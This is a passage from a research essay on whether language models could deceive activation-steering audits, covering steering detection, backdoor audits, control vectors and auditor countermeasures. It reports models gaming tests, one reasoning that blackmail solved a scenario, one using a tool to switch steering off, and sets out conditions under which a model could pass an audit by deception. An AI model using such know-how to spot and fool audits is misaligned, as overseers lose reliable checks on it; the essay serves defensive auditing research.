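| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

The figures are compliance rates. Under random changes of the same size, compliance never exceeded 12%, so the altered models were not simply fragile. But the unaltered Qwen model complied almost as often under perturbation as the altered Gemma model, so a high rate alone doesn't show that somebody has tampered with a model, and an auditor needs the original for comparison.

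Jiang and colleagues ran the same audit on five publicly released models, one of which had deliberately weakened safeguards. None of the other four showed a large difference between targeted and random steering. The clearest difference was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests under targeted steering and 8 of 60 under random steering. They don't claim that ordinary training produces hidden weaknesses like those in their altered models.

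Jiang and colleagues only wanted to know how small a change would make a model harmful, which matters if anyone can download and modify the model. Whether the activations are natural is therefore less important for their interventions than for an audit of a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

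## What a model would need in order to pass an intervention-based audit by deception

The classifiers that hid racial bias from LIME and SHAP met five conditions. A language model would have to meet the same five to pass an audit of its activations by deception:

1. The intervention puts the model into an unnatural state.
2. The model can tell this state from a natural one.
3. It can respond differently in that state.
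4. Its response looks innocent to the auditor.
5. Its behaviour without an intervention stays the same.

Only the claim that steering produces unnatural states has strong support so far. Almost no steered activation matches one that a prompt produces, and Grant and colleagues found that all three interventions they tested produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. The difference matters for deception only if the model can use it.

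### Recognising an altered state

Some models can notice steering, at least when asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B report some injected concepts, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa's best fine-tuned model reports nearly all of them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found internal signals of an injection in a Qwen model that denied there was one. But Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and none of these experiments measured it under realistic audit conditions.

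Singh and colleagues argue that a model must not be able to pass a test of introspection by using cues in the text, and that the test must distinguish a model that represents its own states from one that merely reacts to them. They attribute success on current injection tests to general anomaly detection, which would also respond to strange prompts from ordinary users. A deceptive model that relied on anomaly detection to spot audits would therefore behave well for those users too, much as the COMPAS classifier built to fool SHAP misclassified some real defendants as SHAP queries.

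For a deceptive model, missing an intervention is worse than a false alarm, which only makes the model behave well when nobody is auditing it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to detect steering, and it detects steering 95.5% of the time, like the best fine-tuned model. The probability that it detects the steering in all of 100 independent trials, and so never misbehaves, is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. But trials with the same vector aren't independent. Gemma reported some concepts almost every time and others never, so an auditor who uses one vector 100 times may have picked one that the model always detects.

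### Responding through altered activations

The classifier that Slack and colleagues built chose between two complete rules, and an artificial query did not alter either of them. Steering a language model, by contrast, changes the activation that the rest of the model works from. If *F* stands for everything the model computes after the steered layer, its output is *F*(*h* + α*v*), so *F* must both detect the steering and produce the innocent answer from the altered activation. If the vector suppresses the model's suspicion that it is being tested, it also weakens a likely reason for the model to be careful.

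The evidence that models can overcome this is weak. The fine-tuned models became easier to steer after learning to detect steering. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself in a few per cent of steered answers, but mostly because of the odd text it had already written. OLMo 2 32B used a tool to switch the steering off. In the last two cases, the model could use something outside the altered activations, either its own text or a tool. An auditor can withhold such a tool and keep the tasks short.

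Better behaviour under steering could also be an innocent side effect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering towards one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours and three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could change another without the reverse being true. They were also largely predictable before any steering. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the model's unsteered activations helped predict their direction. An auditor could use such forecasts as a baseline and look more closely at behaviour that was better than predicted, though a poor forecast could also explain the difference.

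### Knowing what the auditor hopes to see

The owner of a biased classifier knows that the regulator is looking for the use of race or gender, but a language model has to work out for itself what would look innocent. This is easy if the scenario offers a chance to delete incriminating files, but much harder if the auditor is testing a hypothesis about how the model computes its answers. An honest model should then change its answer under some interventions but not others, so a model that never changed its answer would look suspicious. The model can't tell from the scenario which interventions should change its answer.

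Noticing a test does not reliably make a model behave better, either. Gravity7's October 2026 essay *The Evaluative Other* describes experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers put Gemini into artificial scenarios. When Gemini recognised a scenario as artificial, its behaviour depended on what it thought the scenario was for. It took more unethical actions when it read the scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. A model that noticed steering could misjudge the auditor's purpose in the same way.

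A model that is being steered is not necessarily being audited. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that it would secretly steer its models on a narrow set of real requests so that they wouldn't help develop frontier models. It changed course within 48 hours and now visibly sends such requests to an older model. If developers steered models more often in ordinary use, a model that behaved well whenever it noticed steering would also have to behave well for some real users.

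The most direct evidence against an innocent-looking response comes from models trained to keep a secret. *AuditBench* (2026) gives models hidden behaviours that they won't confess to, then asks an AI investigator to find them. One of the investigator's tools steers the model with an honesty vector, the difference between its activations on answers to honesty prompts and on answers to deception prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the investigator found 42% to 44% of the hidden behaviours without steering and only 35% to 39% with this tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% with a different steering method and a vector made from new examples.

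Training a model to deny something therefore didn't protect the secret from better steering. But these models had learned to withstand questions, and training against steering might have given a different result. A failed intervention also doesn't necessarily mean the model resisted it, since changing the vector and the method was enough to fix the original tool's poor performance.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues report a similar failure in 16 models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. They steered along a direction based on questions that had helped earlier researchers detect such models, but this switched off the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

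### Leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged

The classifiers built to fool LIME applied the biased rule to every real case in the test data, so hiding the bias did not weaken it. Fine-tuning language models to detect steering had larger side effects. Gemma 2 9B lost most of its mathematical ability, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with far more harmful requests even without steering. Anyone who compared these models with their originals would notice the changes.

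But other methods improved detection with much smaller downsides, and the auditor may have no earlier version of the model for comparison. Detection is also only part of what a deceptive model would need. None of these experiments trained a model to behave well under steering while still misbehaving elsewhere, so they don't show what downsides this would have.

### Where the response would come from

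A person designed the deceptive classifiers, supplied the motive, and trained the detector on queries generated the way LIME or SHAP generates them. Ordinary language model training contains no steered activations, so it neither rewards nor penalises what the model does under steering. Some ability to detect steering does arise as a by-product, as it did in OLMo's preference training. To pass an audit by deception, the model would also need misconduct to hide, a reason to hide it, and a tendency to behave well when it notices interference.

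A capable model might make that link by reasoning from what it had read about audits, without any training on steered activations. Qwen reported far more injections when given an explanatory document, which shows that information in a prompt can bring out detection. This result is not evidence that a model would use detection strategically.

This difference between classifiers and language models would shrink if developers trained language models on steered activations, even for a good reason such as making them report interference. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that training on interpretability signals makes those signals less useful, and that evaluations based on steering may have a "limited window of reliability". An auditor should therefore ask whether a model's training included steering. Making the steering vector from an earlier version of the model may also help. Hua et al. (2026)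 did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, so the training that made their model behave differently in evaluations could not have influenced the vector, though it could still have changed how the model responded to the vector.

A search found no documented case of a model deliberately gaming an intervention-based audit. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, which looks for steering that models rarely report, presents such gaming as a future risk and does not claim that it has compromised any evaluation. Models do game ordinary tests. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 reasons at significant rates about being graded and doesn't always say so.

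The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because a successful deception would look like a good audit result. Researchers could see that their classifiers had fooled LIME and SHAP only because they had built the classifiers and knew the hidden rule.

### Varying the interventions

Deception that works against one method may not work against another. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and Gemma 2 9B, which had learned to detect difference-in-means vectors, missed most vectors of very different kinds. An auditor can therefore use several kinds of vector and several layers, and keep the selection private until the audit is over.

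Small variations in the audit may not be enough to prevent a model from detecting it. Gemma 2 9B detected 84% to 93% of injections whether they were at the first, middle or last token of the prompt. Classifiers built to fool SHAP also had some success against LIME. Larger variations may stop the steering from working. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* reports that in Gemma 3 27B, injections in early layers barely affected the answers, while those in late layers often just replaced individual words with the steered concept.

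The more settings an auditor tries, the more likely one of them is to produce a misleading result by chance. If each of 20 independent settings has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The auditor should decide on the settings in advance and report all of them. Outsiders also can't check a method that is kept secret. Publishing it after the audit solves this, but the description may then enter the training data of later models.

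### Reporting divergence and using random vectors

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from natural ones. This helps readers judge which results may be artefacts, but a small distance does not rule out detection or a hidden pathway.

Random vectors mainly protect against false alarms, but deception would cause a false pass. A model that behaves well under both the test vector and random vectors may be honest or hiding something. A more informative control uses scenarios in which the model sometimes misbehaves without steering. If random vectors make it behave better, the model may become cautious whenever something disturbs it. Side effects and general damage could also improve its behavior, so the improvement wouldn't prove deception.

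The right comparison also depends on how the auditor makes the control vectors. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. For small changes, this amount is approximately

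½α²*v*ᵀ*Fv*

where the matrix *F* (here the Fisher information, not the later layers) measures how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. If *v*ᵀ*Fv* is four times as large for one vector as for another, the first needs half the strength.

Luo and colleagues also made controls from the same activation pairs as the real vector, by randomly flipping the sign of each difference before averaging. This should remove the concept, but it often leaves much of it in place. If every difference were (1, 0), for example, every control would be a multiple of (1, 0), so it would point in the same direction as the real vector or the opposite one.

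The table compares the controls with the real vector, which raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 logits.

| Control directions | Cosine similarity with the real vector of at least 0.5 | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
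| Same data with random signs | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions had about a quarter of the real vector's effect on average, and none had a larger effect than the real vector, so it was not just an arbitrary disturbance. But the effect may not have come from the intended concept, because vectors with a cosine similarity to the real one of only about 0.3 still had 73% of its effect. The four controls that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it, so they are weak evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities with the test result. They measured the link between similarity and effect for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model.

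An auditor also can't rely on control results from another model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that random controls had much smaller effects than the most effective test-related vector in Claude Opus 4.6. But in the replication, which gentic.news identifies as a study of the open-weight model GLM-5, unrelated vectors matched the effect of the test-related ones, which undermined the result. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage from steering in a model's written answers, so an auditor should also read what the steered model writes.

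### Comparing with evidence that needs no intervention

An auditor can read activations without changing them, so the model has no interference to notice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

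The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every description is true. Even a correct description would show only what the model represents during the test, not how it would act without its suspicion, which is what steering is meant to test.

Agreement between two methods is most useful if they fail for different reasons. Suppose steering misses a hidden problem 20% of the time and a reading method misses it 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 6% of the time, but if the reading method fails whenever steering does, both miss it 20% of the time. A steering vector and a classifier made from the same pairs of prompts could easily fail together, because both may miss the relevant representation.

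Records of real use avoid some of these problems, just as a count of decisions on real cases would have exposed the biased classifiers. They are less useful for rare misconduct, because even if an auditor finds none in 10,000 randomly chosen interactions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The auditor must also be able to recognise misconduct in the records, and the most important situations may not have occurred yet.
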